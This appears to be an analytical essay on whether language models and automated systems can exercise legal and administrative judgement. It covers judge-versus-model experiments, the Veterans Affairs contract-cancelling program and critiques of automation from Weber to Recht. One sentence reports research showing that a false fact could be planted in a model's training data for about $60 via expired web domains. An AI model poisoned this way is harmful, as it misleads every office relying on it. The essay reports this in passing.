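In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from the international war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They independently varied whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the papers portrayed the defendant sympathetically or unsympathetically. The precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors had predicted that it would have the larger effect. The rates at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45% between the sympathetic and unsympathetic defendants. The judges' written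 reasons discussed the precedent and policy but did not mention what the defendant was like.

Law students did the opposite. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) reports the same experiment with 91 students from elite American law schools, whose decisions were strongly associated with the precedent but not with sympathy. They also consulted the documents differently from the judges.

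Posner and Saran (2025) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Judge AI*. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, so it resembled the students. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary drafted by the model Claude and edited by Posner and Saran, describes how they then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in another version told it to consider sympathy. It sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts, but then dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Posner and Saran concluded that it was "a formalist judge, not a human judge".

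GPT-4o therefore showed formal rationality in this case, because the result was not affected by the feature of the defendant that the researchers had chosen, which the law treats as irrelevant. The test did not include a fact that the rule omitted but the rule's purpose made important, like the daughter who is moving away, so it leaves open whether GPT-4o would have responded to one.

The summary suggests that experienced judges may depart from rules because they have learned when a rule leads to injustice. That is possible, but the experiment gives little support for it, since a judge who is lenient towards a likeable war criminal may just be biased. The judges' written reasons also concealed the influence of sympathy, so a losing party would have had nothing to dispute on appeal. GPT-4o did better in this respect, since it called sympathy irrelevant and sympathy had no effect on its decisions.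 The judges did not necessarily neglect the law, however, because a weak precedent may deserve little weight. The estimates are also imprecise, because there were only about eight judges for each combination of precedent and defendant. Posner and Saran accept that whether the model was a better or a worse judge depends less on progress in AI than on questions that legal philosophers have disputed for centuries.

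### Results from later models

A second experiment casts some doubt on whether sympathy sways judges. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a case about a car accident, in which they had to choose which state's law applied. Suppose two Nebraska residents crash in Kansas. Under Wyoming's fixed rule, a court applies the law of the place of the accident, which is Kansas. South Dakota's looser standard favours the state most closely connected with the dispute, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both people live, Nebraska. They varied the rule, the place of the accident, and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic. They found no effect of sympathy, and at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions.

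Posner and Saran gave this case to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and reported the results in a follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*. According to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, GPT-5 chose the legally correct state every time, compared with 52% for the judges. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, o4-mini 79% and Llama 4 Maverick 75%, while GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout scored 50%, no better than chance.

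The score counts any departure from Klerman and Spamann's reading of the law as an error, even though a standard is meant to leave a judge some freedom. Posner and Saran concede that judges who seem inconsistent may be deliberately trying to avoid an unjust result. *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* also describes a flaw in the design that Klerman and Spamann acknowledge. The fixed rule always pointed to the law of the place of the accident and the standard always pointed to the law of the shared home, so a judge who preferred one of those laws would appear to respond to the form of the rule.

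Developers have since replaced GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, so these scores don't describe the models an agency could buy now. But an office that switched from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 would have reversed half its answers to this question without any change in the law. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes treating some updates as amendments to the rule that a system applies, which would require an agency to follow the procedure for changing a rule.

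A judge also has to recognise when a rule should give way. *JusticeAxis* (2026) distinguishes two errors in legal judgement, applying a rule too rigidly and using discretion without legal grounds. The newer GPT-5.6 avoided both in 93.8% of cases, but was too rigid in 5.5% and used ungrounded discretion in 0.8%. Claude Sonnet 5 avoided both in 84.4%, and it too erred mostly by being too rigid. The smaller Gemma 4 31B more often erred the other way, using ungrounded discretion in 45.3% of cases and applying rules too rigidly in 20.3%.

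When the researchers added a legal search tool to another small model, Qwen3.8-27B, its ungrounded answers fell from 30.5% to 1.6%, but its rigid answers rose slightly, from 14.8% to 18%. Looking up the law seems to stop a model from inventing grounds, but may not help it see when to make an exception. These results are the best evidence that a current kind of model can do more than follow rules. However, a high benchmark score means agreement with the people who set the reference answers, and competent judges often disagree about the cases that most need judgement.

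Courts often ask what a "reasonable person" would have done, and no statute lists the answer, so everyday standards like this one are a further test of judgement. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) describes how the law professor Christopher Buccafusco and the computer scientists Emily Wenger and Nirav Patel compared chatbots with people. The chatbots performed well in some areas, but the researchers also found worrying trends.

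### Bias and agreement

A model that disregards one irrelevant fact may still be influenced by another. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Sonnet 4, for biases that affect people when they judge crimes. Prestige influenced the models less than it influences people, but the models showed a stronger tendency than people do to think better of someone's character because another person had wronged her. Results varied between models and between runs of the same model.

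Emotion mattered more when researchers had models play jurors. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), simulated jurors held on to early impressions and decided partly by ideology or by affinity with the defendant. An emotional statement could help or harm the defendant. The researchers had assigned the jurors different profiles, so a model may have been reproducing a prejudice that its instructions suggested. GPT-4o resisted such suggestions when it played a judge, but an agency cannot assume that another model in another role will do the same.

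Language models are more consistent with one another than officials are. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that people disagreed on legal questions much more than models from different companies did. But models that agree are not necessarily accurate. The paper cites a study of what ordinary words mean, with questions such as whether a taco is a sandwich. Three models' answers were 19.7 to 24.1 percentage points away from the average human answer, while a typical person's were 21 to 23 points away. Asking a model was therefore about as good a guide to common usage as asking one person chosen at random.

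Agreement between offices that use the same model may harm a claimant who can ask for a second opinion. If two officials each wrongly refuse 10% of good claims, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of good claims will fail twice. If both offices use one model with the same error rate, and it always repeats its answers, the full 10% will fail twice. Outsiders might also influence every office at once. A speaker at a Harvard Law School panel cited Google research that found someone could plant a false fact in a model's training data by spending as little as $60 on expired web domains.

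Coan and Surden (2025) compare the apparent neutrality of a model's legal analysis with the hope among legal formalists, going back at least to Jeremy Bentham, of removing the judge's subjectivity from the law. But someone still has to choose the model and write its instructions, and in one notorious use of a language model by the American government, a single engineer did both.

### The Veterans Affairs contracts

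The US Department of Veterans Affairs runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics for former members of the armed forces. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a review of all its contracts within 30 days. The department had about 90,000, according to the investigative news organisation ProPublica, so reviewers would have had to get through 3,000 a day. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the new Department of Government Efficiency with no experience of health care or government, quickly wrote a program that used a language model to pick out what he called "munchable" contracts, meaning those to cancel.

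The instructions, which ProPublica obtained, told the model to describe whom each contract was with, what it provided and who benefited, and to mark as munchable anything that was not "directly supporting patient care", except systems that hold medical records. ProPublica reported that the program gave the model only about the first 2,500 words of a contract and no background on how the department worked.

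The model marked a contract for internet service as "munchable", although hospitals need the internet. According to ProPublica, it also wrongly valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each. Lavingia had used cheap, outdated models. He acknowledged mistakes and told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says."

The department replied that its staff had reviewed every contract on the list, and it defended the exercise as a "commonsense precedent". It cancelled nearly 600 contracts. At least two dozen were on the program's list, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device for developing cancer treatments and one for tools to measure and improve nursing care. Staff may have had their own reasons to cancel those contracts, so the overlap does not show that the model's label was decisive. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the department's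 inspector general to investigate. According to ProPublica, they complained that the list of cancelled contracts they had received was "riddled with errors and inaccuracies".

If the senators are right, the wider round of cancellations was partly self-defeating, whatever part the program played. In a letter published by the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee, they wrote that the department, while claiming to reduce waste, had ordered the cancellation of more than a dozen contracts for detecting waste, fraud and abuse.

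The department's case is poor evidence of how well a language model can judge, because an expert official could not have judged well from the same material. It does illustrate a limit of reading contracts, which rarely explain, even in full, what would happen on a ward if they ended. Somebody must know that to apply "directly supporting patient care", a criterion as vague as "substantial help with daily living". Lavingia's program left out any fact that was not in the first 2,500 words, just as the old forms left out facts that had no field. Because the model produced a fluent description of every contract, a hurried reviewer might not notice what was missing.

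### Who decides when a model drafts

Governments now use AI widely. Caputo cites an official inventory for 2025 that lists 3,611 uses by American federal agencies, 445 of them "high-impact", though not all of these uses involve language models. Courts have begun to use AI too. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner cited surveys in which most federal judges said they used AI tools in some way. One appeal judge had asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He disclosed this and found the answer helpful, although the case was decided on another point. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, reject the claim that such consultations make legal interpretation more objective.

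Officials usually answer worries about AI judgement by promising that a person will decide. In February 2026 a federal appeals court commented on a judge who had told a newspaper how he used AI in a case about Texas election law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) quotes the court's reminder, taken from a senator, that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment".

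This is hard to guarantee if the model has chosen the documents and written the draft. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, compares the problem to one in imperial China. After a rebellion in the eighth century, Tang emperors used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military orders because the regular bureaucracy was slow. The eunuchs gradually gained the power to put some reports before the emperor and delay others, which let them influence his decisions even though he still had the final word. Niu argues that an official who receives a polished draft is in a similar position, since approving it takes much less work than going back to the records.

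A language model's draft ruling can be very misleading. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) gave several older models the Polish exam for members of the National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public contracts. With access to legal sources, GPT-4.1 answered up to 88.4% of the knowledge questions correctly, but examiners gave its draft ruling 37 out of 100, the highest mark of any model. They found that it had raised a problem that was not in the case, and one said that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Newer models may write much better rulings, but reviewers would then have to read even more carefully to find the remaining mistakes.

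Niu also compared countries from 2016 to 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. Niu takes this as a sign that such governments may absorb failures before the public learns of them. They may also have fewer failures in the first place, and the data cannot separate the two explanations.

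### Officials as moral agents

Schmitz and Bryson's account of bureaucracy suggests that a model would be a poor replacement for officials even if it passed every test in the table, gave its real reasons and never tired. On their account, an office depends on staff who are moral agents, meaning people who can answer for what they do.

Part of the argument is about control. Legislators can trust an agency partly because its staff have something to lose. An official knows that if she ignores the law, she may miss a promotion, lose her job or go to prison. A model has no career or freedom to lose, so these threats cannot restrain it. Schmitz and Bryson think accountability requires this responsiveness to penalties.

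They also argue, drawing on Zacka's work, that a public service should keep government stable over the long term. Officials have different moral outlooks. Some officials are quick to see hardship and others are alert to fraud, and over many cases they correct each other's excesses. Some also question instructions or expose wrongdoing. If one model replaces them all, the office has a single outlook and may be less able to resist an extreme policy. Making the model more accurate would not restore the variety of outlooks.

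The argument requires only that people sometimes resist. An obvious objection is that moral agents designed Robodebt and demanded full repayment from Dutch parents, and fear of punishment did not stop them. But Australian government lawyers did warn about averaging, and although they did not stop the scheme, the Royal Commission could later cite their warning.

Models can also refuse, as Claude Sonnet 4 occasionally did in the 2026 study of judicial biases. But such a refusal follows from how a developer trained the model, and an agency that dislikes it can buy a different model. The agency could also dismiss an official who refused, but she might then speak to a newspaper or a court.

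Schmitz and Bryson call an arrangement in which responsibility disappears an "ethics sink", and they attribute it to design decisions rather than to the technology. They would let an agency use an AI system if people remain clearly accountable, if the staff who use it can check that it works, and if it weakens neither the agency's faithfulness to the law nor its long-term stability. On these terms the model is a tool and does not itself need to fear punishment. Niu's argument suggests that the requirement for staff to be able to check the system will be the hardest to meet, because agencies often buy such tools to save the time that checking takes.

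Posner gives a related reason for keeping human judges in cases that could go either way. He said he wanted a person to flip the coin "so we can argue about it". Being able to argue about a decision helps only if someone who can change it has time to listen.

### Letters that nobody has time to read

Many officials do not have that time. When overloaded staff take the shortcuts that Lipsky described, a claimant may receive no individual consideration even though a moral agent signs the decision. In *All rise for JudgeGPT*, Feiner describes how Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, used to review complaints that lower courts had overlooked important evidence. She is now helping to develop an AI arbitrator, which would also make mistakes but would have enough time for every case. For a claimant with a complicated history, the realistic alternative to a model may be an official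 who reads only the first page of her file.

Caputo argues more broadly that agencies have had to become more complicated to deal with complicated problems, which has made them harder for courts and the public to oversee. Changing one number in an American air quality standard took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation. Caputo thinks agencies could use AI to work through this much text, while courts and citizens could use it to find the assumptions behind a decision. He proposes requiring agencies to document and audit their systems, and having judges give more weight to decisions that rely on audited ones. However, an agency with weak audits could use the same tools to produce longer explanations.

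A model can give staff more time for individual judgement without making any decisions itself. Suppose an agency's staff have 5,000 hours a year for 20,000 claims, or 15 minutes each. A model reads every letter and flags 2,500 that mention something important missing from the form. If staff spend five minutes on each of the other claims, they have about 85 minutes for each flagged one. The woman whose daughter is moving away would then have her case considered properly by a person who is accountable for the result.

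The risk falls on people whose letters the model wrongly leaves unflagged, because each of those letters now gets five minutes instead of 15. Like the doctors in the care-management programme, the officials might never notice whom the software had missed. To guard against this, they could also fully read 500 unflagged letters chosen at random, which would reduce the time for each full reading from 85 minutes to about 72.

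## The argument that such failures are inherent in automation

An agency can look for its own mistakes by paying officials to read, for example, 500 randomly chosen letters that its system did not flag. Some critics of automation expect agencies to stop these checks as soon as money is short. Others think serious mistakes would remain however careful the checks were. Both groups may call the failures inherent in automation, but they disagree about the cause, and evidence for one view may have no bearing on the other.

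### Three meanings of "inherent"

A failure is *logically* inherent if no automated system could avoid it, however well people designed and ran it. Suppose two claimants have identical entries on a form, but only one of them is an amputee. A program that applies a fixed rule to the form must give them the same answer. Adding a field for amputations would prevent this mistake, so to show that the failure is logically inherent, a critic must argue that every form would leave out some difference that matters.

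A failure is *organisationally* inherent if an automated system could avoid it, but the organisations that use such systems usually have reasons not to prevent it. For example, an agency that buys software to save on wages may well dismiss the people who could check its results, although the technology does not require this. Michigan's unemployment agency laid off several hundred staff around the time it introduced MiDAS. Ritzer's remark that irrationality is a by-product of rationalization, and not part of it, makes most sense as a claim that failures are organisationally inherent.

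A failure is *technically* inherent if it results from the methods that engineers have at the time. For example, an eligibility program of the 1990s could not interpret a claimant's letter, but a language model can.

If a failure is logically inherent in automation, a government can avoid it only by leaving the decision to people. Fixing an organisational failure requires changes to budgets, staffing or law, while replacing the software may fix a technical one.

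### The argument in five steps

The fullest version of the argument runs as follows.

1. Before a decision can be automatic, somebody has to fix its target and the facts that may count.
2. No such list contains everything that matters.
3. The harder a system optimises, the more its omissions cost.
4. Organisations automate to save money, and this discourages them from finding and correcting mistakes.
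5. Human judgement would do better.

If all five claims are true, automation will regularly produce self-defeating and unreasonable results that officials would have avoided. The claim about human judgement is essential, because a program's failures prove little until someone compares them with officials' failures. The best-known critics of technology concentrate on the earlier claims, and some do not think the failures are logically inherent.

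### Ellul and Marcuse on technology

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul took the broadest view in *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954. He used "technique" to mean every method, whether in farming, advertising or government, that people have arrived at by reasoning and that is the most efficient of its time. He thought people stop choosing between methods once they can measure which is more efficient. If a benefits office learns that one procedure takes half as long as another, it adopts the faster one, and an official who objects on other grounds looks obstinate. Each method also causes problems that call for further methods. Software that accuses more claimants leads to more appeals, and the agency may then buy software to handle them.

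Ellul described a powerful tendency, but in a foreword to the American edition he wrote that his forecast would fail if enough people recognised the threat and decided to resist it. People have sometimes done so. Australian administrators shelved "robo-planning", and the UK government abandoned England's grading model, but only after critics objected in each case. Both methods were efficient by their own measures, so efficiency did not make the choice automatic.

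Herbert Marcuse, a philosopher of the Frankfurt School, thought Weber had made technology look more neutral than it is. Weber defined an economy as formally rational to the extent that people can and do calculate in it. In an essay in *Negations*, Marcuse argued that a completely planned economy should be more rational by this definition than a capitalist one, because private firms' interests limit what anyone can calculate. Yet Weber treated private enterprise, and workers who do not own their tools, as technical necessities. Marcuse concluded that Weber had built capitalist values into a definition he presented as value-free. Weber had a possible reply, since he thought exact accounting needs prices that only competing firms can produce. Even so, a standard of efficiency can contain assumptions about who should be in charge.

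Marcuse extended the point to machines. In his view "technology itself is domination", because rulers' purposes shape how a machine is built, before anybody uses it. Suppose a fraud-detection program has forty fields for signs of dishonesty by claimants and none for signs of error by the agency. It favours the agency however fairly the staff use it.

Marcuse ends by rejecting the idea that the harm is logically inherent, although his argument may seem to imply it. He writes that technical reason "can be changed in its very structure" and could then help to free people. He thought Weber had mistaken the product of one kind of society for something inevitable. Marcuse therefore attributes the harm to how a whole society is organised. He says little about what a different technical reason would look like, so it is hard to know what would count as achieving it.

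### Weizenbaum on judgement

Weizenbaum came to the subject through ELIZA, a program he wrote in the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist. It did this mostly by turning a person's typed statements into questions or asking to hear more. He chose this role because the patient supplies the subject matter, so the program needed no knowledge of the world. *Wisdom and Machines* (Angus, 1979) describes Weizenbaum's astonishment when people welcomed ELIZA as a foundation for efficient electronic therapy.

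In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum tried to explain their reaction. A short summary, SSRC's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, sets out his distinction between deciding, a calculation that can be programmed, and choosing, which requires judgement that can take account of emotions and other non-mathematical factors. He attacked what he called the "imperialism of instrumental reason", the habit of treating every problem as a technical one. Lecture notes on the book, University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason*, give one of his examples. Scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam did not think a moral objection was enough, so they suggested the widespread use of landmines instead, without challenging the end that both methods served.

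The University of St Andrews' *What computers shouldn't do* lists legal cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning among the decisions Weizenbaum thought computers should not make. As Angus quotes him, he thought the limit was ethical, not mathematical. He argued that since nobody now knows how to make computers wise, people should not now give them tasks that demand wisdom. This version of the argument depends on current technology and would no longer apply if somebody built a wise computer.

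But Weizenbaum also believed that no computer could simulate one kind of understanding, which would make the limit logical. *Schlecht gealtert* (Sarasin, 2022) quotes Weizenbaum's description of hearing "with the third ear" a living truth beyond all standards of proof. An argument that relies on such truths has little to offer people who do not already recognize them.

Sarasin finds the book contradictory because Weizenbaum insists both that computers merely follow the logic people give them and that they are autonomous machines that threaten human autonomy. Sarasin also recalls an objection by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, who thought the dangers lay in global power structures, not in technology. Angus objects that Weizenbaum describes the defects of calculation at length but leaves judgement undefined. Without some account of judgement, nobody can tell whether an official who departs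 from a rule is exercising judgement or acting on prejudice.

### Facts and targets fixed in advance

In *The formal rationality of artificial intelligence-based algorithms and the problem of bias*, Nishant, Schneckenberg and Ravishankar (2024) apply Weber's terms to current software. They argue that researchers have blamed biased results on engineers' limitations and biased data, and have neglected how the programs calculate. They first analysed texts closely to find meanings that depended on context. They then combined machine learning that finds its own groups in the data with machine learning that learns from labelled examples, and found that the programs evaluated the categories mechanically. Finally, they used an AI tool to illustrate poor performance in complex contexts. They conclude that formal rationality can lead to bias and bad decisions even when the data come from a largely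 unbiased setting.

If such failures are inherent in automation, an agency cannot cure every bias by cleaning its data. But tests of particular programs don't establish that every program must miss the same things. Language models can use facts in a letter that no form has a field for, so people no longer have to list every relevant fact before automating a decision. Somebody still has to choose the instruction the model follows, such as "award a carer to anyone who needs substantial help".

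Like a program's instructions and data, statutes and officials' files never cover everything that matters. The American rule on residence made no provision for a pilot who spent part of his five years in Antarctica, and an official cannot consider a staircase that the claimant never mentions. Any general rule must therefore omit something, whether an official or a program applies it. The programmer Kun makes a similar complaint about *The Irrational Decision* (2026), Benjamin Recht's book on how people came to let computers choose for them. Kun largely agrees with Recht about the limits of mathematics, but argues that all the failures in the book could have happened with pencil and paper.

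As Alkhatib and Bernstein argue, officials have a chance to notice an omission before they decide. How much that chance matters depends on how often they use it, so the case against fixed lists depends on the claim that human judgement would do better.

### Disputes about what to optimise

Recht thinks mathematical methods work very well on suitable problems. In Kun's summary, a suitable problem has an unambiguous, measurable and stable objective and can be expressed as an optimisation. Those with a stake in the result must also agree that a mathematical answer is good enough, even if it does not capture everything. Chip design met these conditions. Engineers simplified it by using standard components, and software then found good arrangements of them, which produced faster chips that could run more demanding software. But "societies are not computer chips", as Recht writes in a passage that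 Programmable Mutter quotes. Engineers also sealed chips off from their surroundings, and no government can do that to a population.

His most important claim for government is that no optimisation settles a dispute over what to optimise. Programmable Mutter illustrates it with a town that can pay for a playground or a fire station but not both. Suppose that, on some agreed scale, the playground scores 8 for its benefit to families and 2 for safety, while the fire station scores 3 and 6. Let *w* be the weight the town gives to families and 1 − *w* the weight it gives to safety. The totals are

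playground: 8*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 6*w*

fire station: 3*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6 − 3*w*

The playground scores higher overall if *w* is greater than 4/9. A computer can calculate that threshold, which may help the council see what it is arguing about. It can also rule out any plan that scores lower than another on both criteria, but it cannot determine what *w* should be. The council could put *w* to a vote, or have software predict the vote, but it would then already have decided that the majority's preference should set *w*.

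This limit is logical, so better engineering will not remove it. However, a council without a computer also has to choose this weight, and once it has chosen, software can do the rest. Cho, in *The Irrational Decision by Recht*, quotes a line from the book that is close to Weizenbaum's distinction: "Machines can make decisions. Only people can choose." The danger in practice is that a formula hides the choice. If a programmer sets *w* at a half because that looks neutral, the town gets a playground, and the councillors may never learn that the weight was open to debate.

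Other limits in Recht's account are technical. In Programmable Mutter's reading, the only way to learn whether machine learning can solve a problem is to build a working solution. Recht notes that nobody knows how to turn "good driver" into a clean statistical outcome. Yet engineers have made self-driving cars practical in more places than before, so people can sometimes automate a task before they can define precisely what doing it well means.

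### Optimising harder

The theorem on omitted attributes supports the claim that harder optimisation makes omissions more harmful, but only if the omitted attributes compete with the target for resources and nobody intervenes. An organisation can also optimise less. Herbert Simon, an economist who helped to found artificial intelligence, observed that people with limited time and information usually settle for a result that is good enough. Designers can build this approach, which he called satisficing, into software.

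In the earlier example of a website, total value started at 16, peaked at 20 and ended at about 14. Suppose the designers tell the machine to stop when revenue and engagement together reach 13. If it has taken equally from the two omitted attributes, the total is about 18.6, still above the starting value. A limit of 10 would give the highest total, but designers who cannot measure well-being cannot identify that limit, so they can only choose a cautious one and accept less revenue.

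That cost makes the problem partly organisational. The same is true when an agency revises its program each year to reduce spending, since its budget may require the revisions but the software does not.

### Savings that discourage correction

The cases support the claim about savings well. Each wrongful refusal improved the invented agency's accounts when few people appealed, and both Michigan and Australia made it hard for people to contest the software's findings.

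Long dependence on an automated system could weaken people's ability to correct it, as well as their incentive to do so. *Insights from "The Machine Stops" to Better Understand Rational Assumptions* (Lindebaum, Vesa and den Hond, 2020) examines algorithmic decisions through E. M. Forster's 1909 short story. Its characters live underground in separate rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies everything they need. The paper interprets Vashti, who is content with this life, as an embodiment of formal rationality, and her son Kuno, who wants to see the surface, as representing the capacity for substantive rationality. When the Machine begins to fail, people complain, get used to the defects and finally pray to its instruction book.

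Forster's story describes a plausible sequence in which people adjust to a declining service because they can no longer imagine another. Because it is fiction, it is not evidence of how often this happens. The Machine could run on pneumatic tubes instead of algorithms, so the story is about dependence on any system that people cannot repair. A town that relied on one doctor might have the same problem.

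The best objection to the claim about savings is that it describes institutions rather than automation. Governments also cut staff and discourage appeals without using computers, and an agency with a different budget or different duties would have different reasons for automating. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, who studied with Marcuse, developed a more general version of this argument. He argued that efficiency alone never determines a design, because engineers can usually build several workable versions, and the choice between them reflects the interests of those with influence. One of his examples is Minitel, a French network of home terminals from the 1980s. The telephone authority intended it mainly for looking up information, but users turned it into a way to message each other. They could not have changed its purpose if that purpose had been inherent in the equipment.

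*Making Choices Rational* makes a related argument about the origins of AI. Simon influenced both the study of organisations and the early development of AI, and in both he treated a decision as a choice between alternatives, made by a person or machine processing information. Managers now find AI tools natural partly because the two fields share this view of decisions. The paper calls the connection an "elective affinity", a term borrowed from Weber, meaning a close relationship that is neither natural nor inevitable, and concludes that AI could have taken a different form.

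*Making Choices Rational* discusses one alternative, the organisation theorist James March's "logic of appropriateness". A person who follows it asks what kind of situation she is in and what somebody in her position should do, instead of comparing the consequences of each option. A nurse who stays with a dying patient after her shift may be deciding this way. An organisation that viewed decisions this way might want software that helps its staff find relevant precedents or colleagues, rather than software that gives them a score.

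These arguments are convincing against the view that software by itself makes agencies careless, but they are less reassuring to a claimant. A practice that could have been avoided can still be very hard to change, particularly after an agency has dismissed its experienced staff. Minitel's users could also change the network by using it differently, but people refused benefits can't change the program that way because they have no service to use.

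### Comparing officials with formulas

The most direct tests have been of the claim that human judgement would do better. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of combining information about a person. In the clinical method, an expert considers the facts and forms a view, while in the statistical method, a formula combines the facts using relations found in past cases. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies of predictions, such as whether a prisoner would stay out of jail on parole, and found none in which the experts did better than the formula.

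Later research mostly agreed. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes Meehl's 1996 preface, which describes William Grove and colleagues' meta-analysis of 136 studies from many fields. According to lecture notes from the University of Minnesota, the formula did better in 63 studies, the two methods did about equally well in 65, and the experts did better in eight.

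Experts usually predicted less accurately than formulas even when they had extra information. In a study of parole by John Carroll and colleagues, interviewers rated how violent each prisoner might be. Their ratings correlated at 0.27 with the seriousness of the crimes for which parolees were later convicted, where 1 would be a perfect match. A record of whether the person had used heroin correlated at 0.45. In 1974 Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan found that even formulas with randomly chosen weights could predict better than experts, provided that each fact counted in the right direction. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from applying one rule consistently, which in Weber's terms is a success for formal rationality more than for optimisation.

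Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, accepts Meehl's finding and asks when it applies. The comparisons behind it need a small set of possible outcomes and machine-readable data. They also score each method by its average success, which gives a built-in advantage to a formula fitted to maximise that average. Recht calls this "metrical determinism".

Suppose 100 patients have identical records and 70 of them will recover. A formula that predicts recovery for everyone is right 70% of the time. A doctor who has no further information predicts recovery for 70 patients, chosen at random, and no recovery for the other 30. She can expect to be right in 70% of the first group and 30% of the second, or

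0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58 cases out of 100

Her predictions have the correct proportions, but she still loses to the formula. To beat it, she must notice something missing from the records. If she can say what it is and somebody records it, the next version of the formula can use it to match her accuracy. Recht concludes that if people can measure an advantage, they can build it into a machine.

The formula also gives the wrong forecast for all 30 patients who will not recover, and judging the formula by its average score means accepting those errors. One of these patients might reasonably want a doctor who kept looking for signs that she was different, although her preference is not evidence that the doctor would find any.

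Recht's conditions limit what Meehl's comparisons prove about welfare or schooling. Researchers can check whether a claimant entered a nursing home within a year, but no later event shows whether she needed "substantial help". In such cases, no one has tested whether officials would do better or worse. Prediction is also only part of a decision. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, a 2024 paper about medicine, points out that better statistical forecasts do not by themselves show that patients would do better if doctors always followed guidelines. A guideline may predict a drug's benefits accurately, but a particular patient may care more about its side effects.

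### The bail study

Bail decisions are a harder test than a parole questionnaire, because judges deal with defendants in court and a mistake can put an innocent person in jail. After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant will await trial at home or in jail. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used records from New York City to train a program that predicted which defendants would fail to appear in court. They then simulated releasing people in order of predicted risk. They found that this could reduce what they called "crime", which in the New York simulation mainly meant failing to appear, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

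The judges had also released almost half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and 56% of those released failed to appear. Mullainathan, one of the researchers, later said inconsistency was part of the wider problem. Different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and a single judge may treat similar cases differently from day to day.

Kleinberg and colleagues recognised that the comparison was difficult because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The program could therefore learn only from defendants whom judges had released. Suppose judges release young men only if their families come to court, and these men nearly always return for trial. If the records do not mention families, the program will rate all young men as safe. Releasing the jailed young men would then lead to more absences than the program predicted.

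The researchers partly overcame this by comparing strict and lenient judges, to whom the courts assigned cases almost at random. Lenient judges release many people whom strict judges would jail, so the researchers could use the lenient judges' records to see how such people behave when released. The method provides no evidence about defendants whom every judge would jail.

Judges may also care about things the program does not predict, such as preventing violence or reducing racial inequality. The study found that the simulated policy could also reduce violent crime and racial disparities, but judges may have other aims. For example, a judge who releases a father so that he can keep his job may knowingly accept a higher risk. A fair comparison must also hold the number of releases constant, because a judge who releases more people will see more of them fail to appear, even if she predicts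 as well as the program.

The gains also come from a simulation in which the program's ranking decides every case. A real judge would probably receive the ranking as advice and might ignore it, rightly or wrongly. The study is therefore strong evidence that judges often predict badly, but weaker evidence about what would happen if a city adopted the program. It still refutes any general claim that human judgement would do better.

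### The exchange over "The Optimization Trap"

The management scholar Dariusz Jemielniak revived the argument in his 2026 paper *The Optimization Trap*. He accepts that AI usually calculates better than people but argues that it often makes organisations less rational. His broad notion of rationality includes noticing when a category no longer fits and asking whether a goal is worth pursuing.

He identifies four mechanisms. First, organisations replace their goals with proxies. Second, staff defer to automated recommendations. He cites experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people with an automated aid followed incorrect advice and overlooked problems that the aid had not flagged. Third, data leave out the context of a case, as when a homeless person applies to a welfare system that requires a fixed address. Fourth, precise answers discourage people from questioning the target.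 He adds that an employee can argue with a manager's reasons for refusing her a promotion, but a score is harder to dispute because it looks like a measurement.

Jemielniak is ambiguous about whether these effects are inherent. He denies that AI is inherently irrational, yet writes that the mechanisms "follow directly from what AI is", a technology that formalises, computes and optimises. Both claims can be true if the mechanisms differ in kind. Many programs use proxies and discard context, as does any organisation that uses forms, to some degree. Deferring to software and failing to question it are human habits that depend on how much time people have and on what happens to someone who overrules it.

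In her published response, *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, Przegalinska objects that Jemielniak compares real software with ideal people. She points out that human organisations also suppress doubts, citing Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which showed how an organisation's routines and culture can keep its members from recognising that something is going wrong. She also notes that Simon, whose account of limited human rationality Jemielniak uses against AI, spent decades trying to extend human reasoning with computers.

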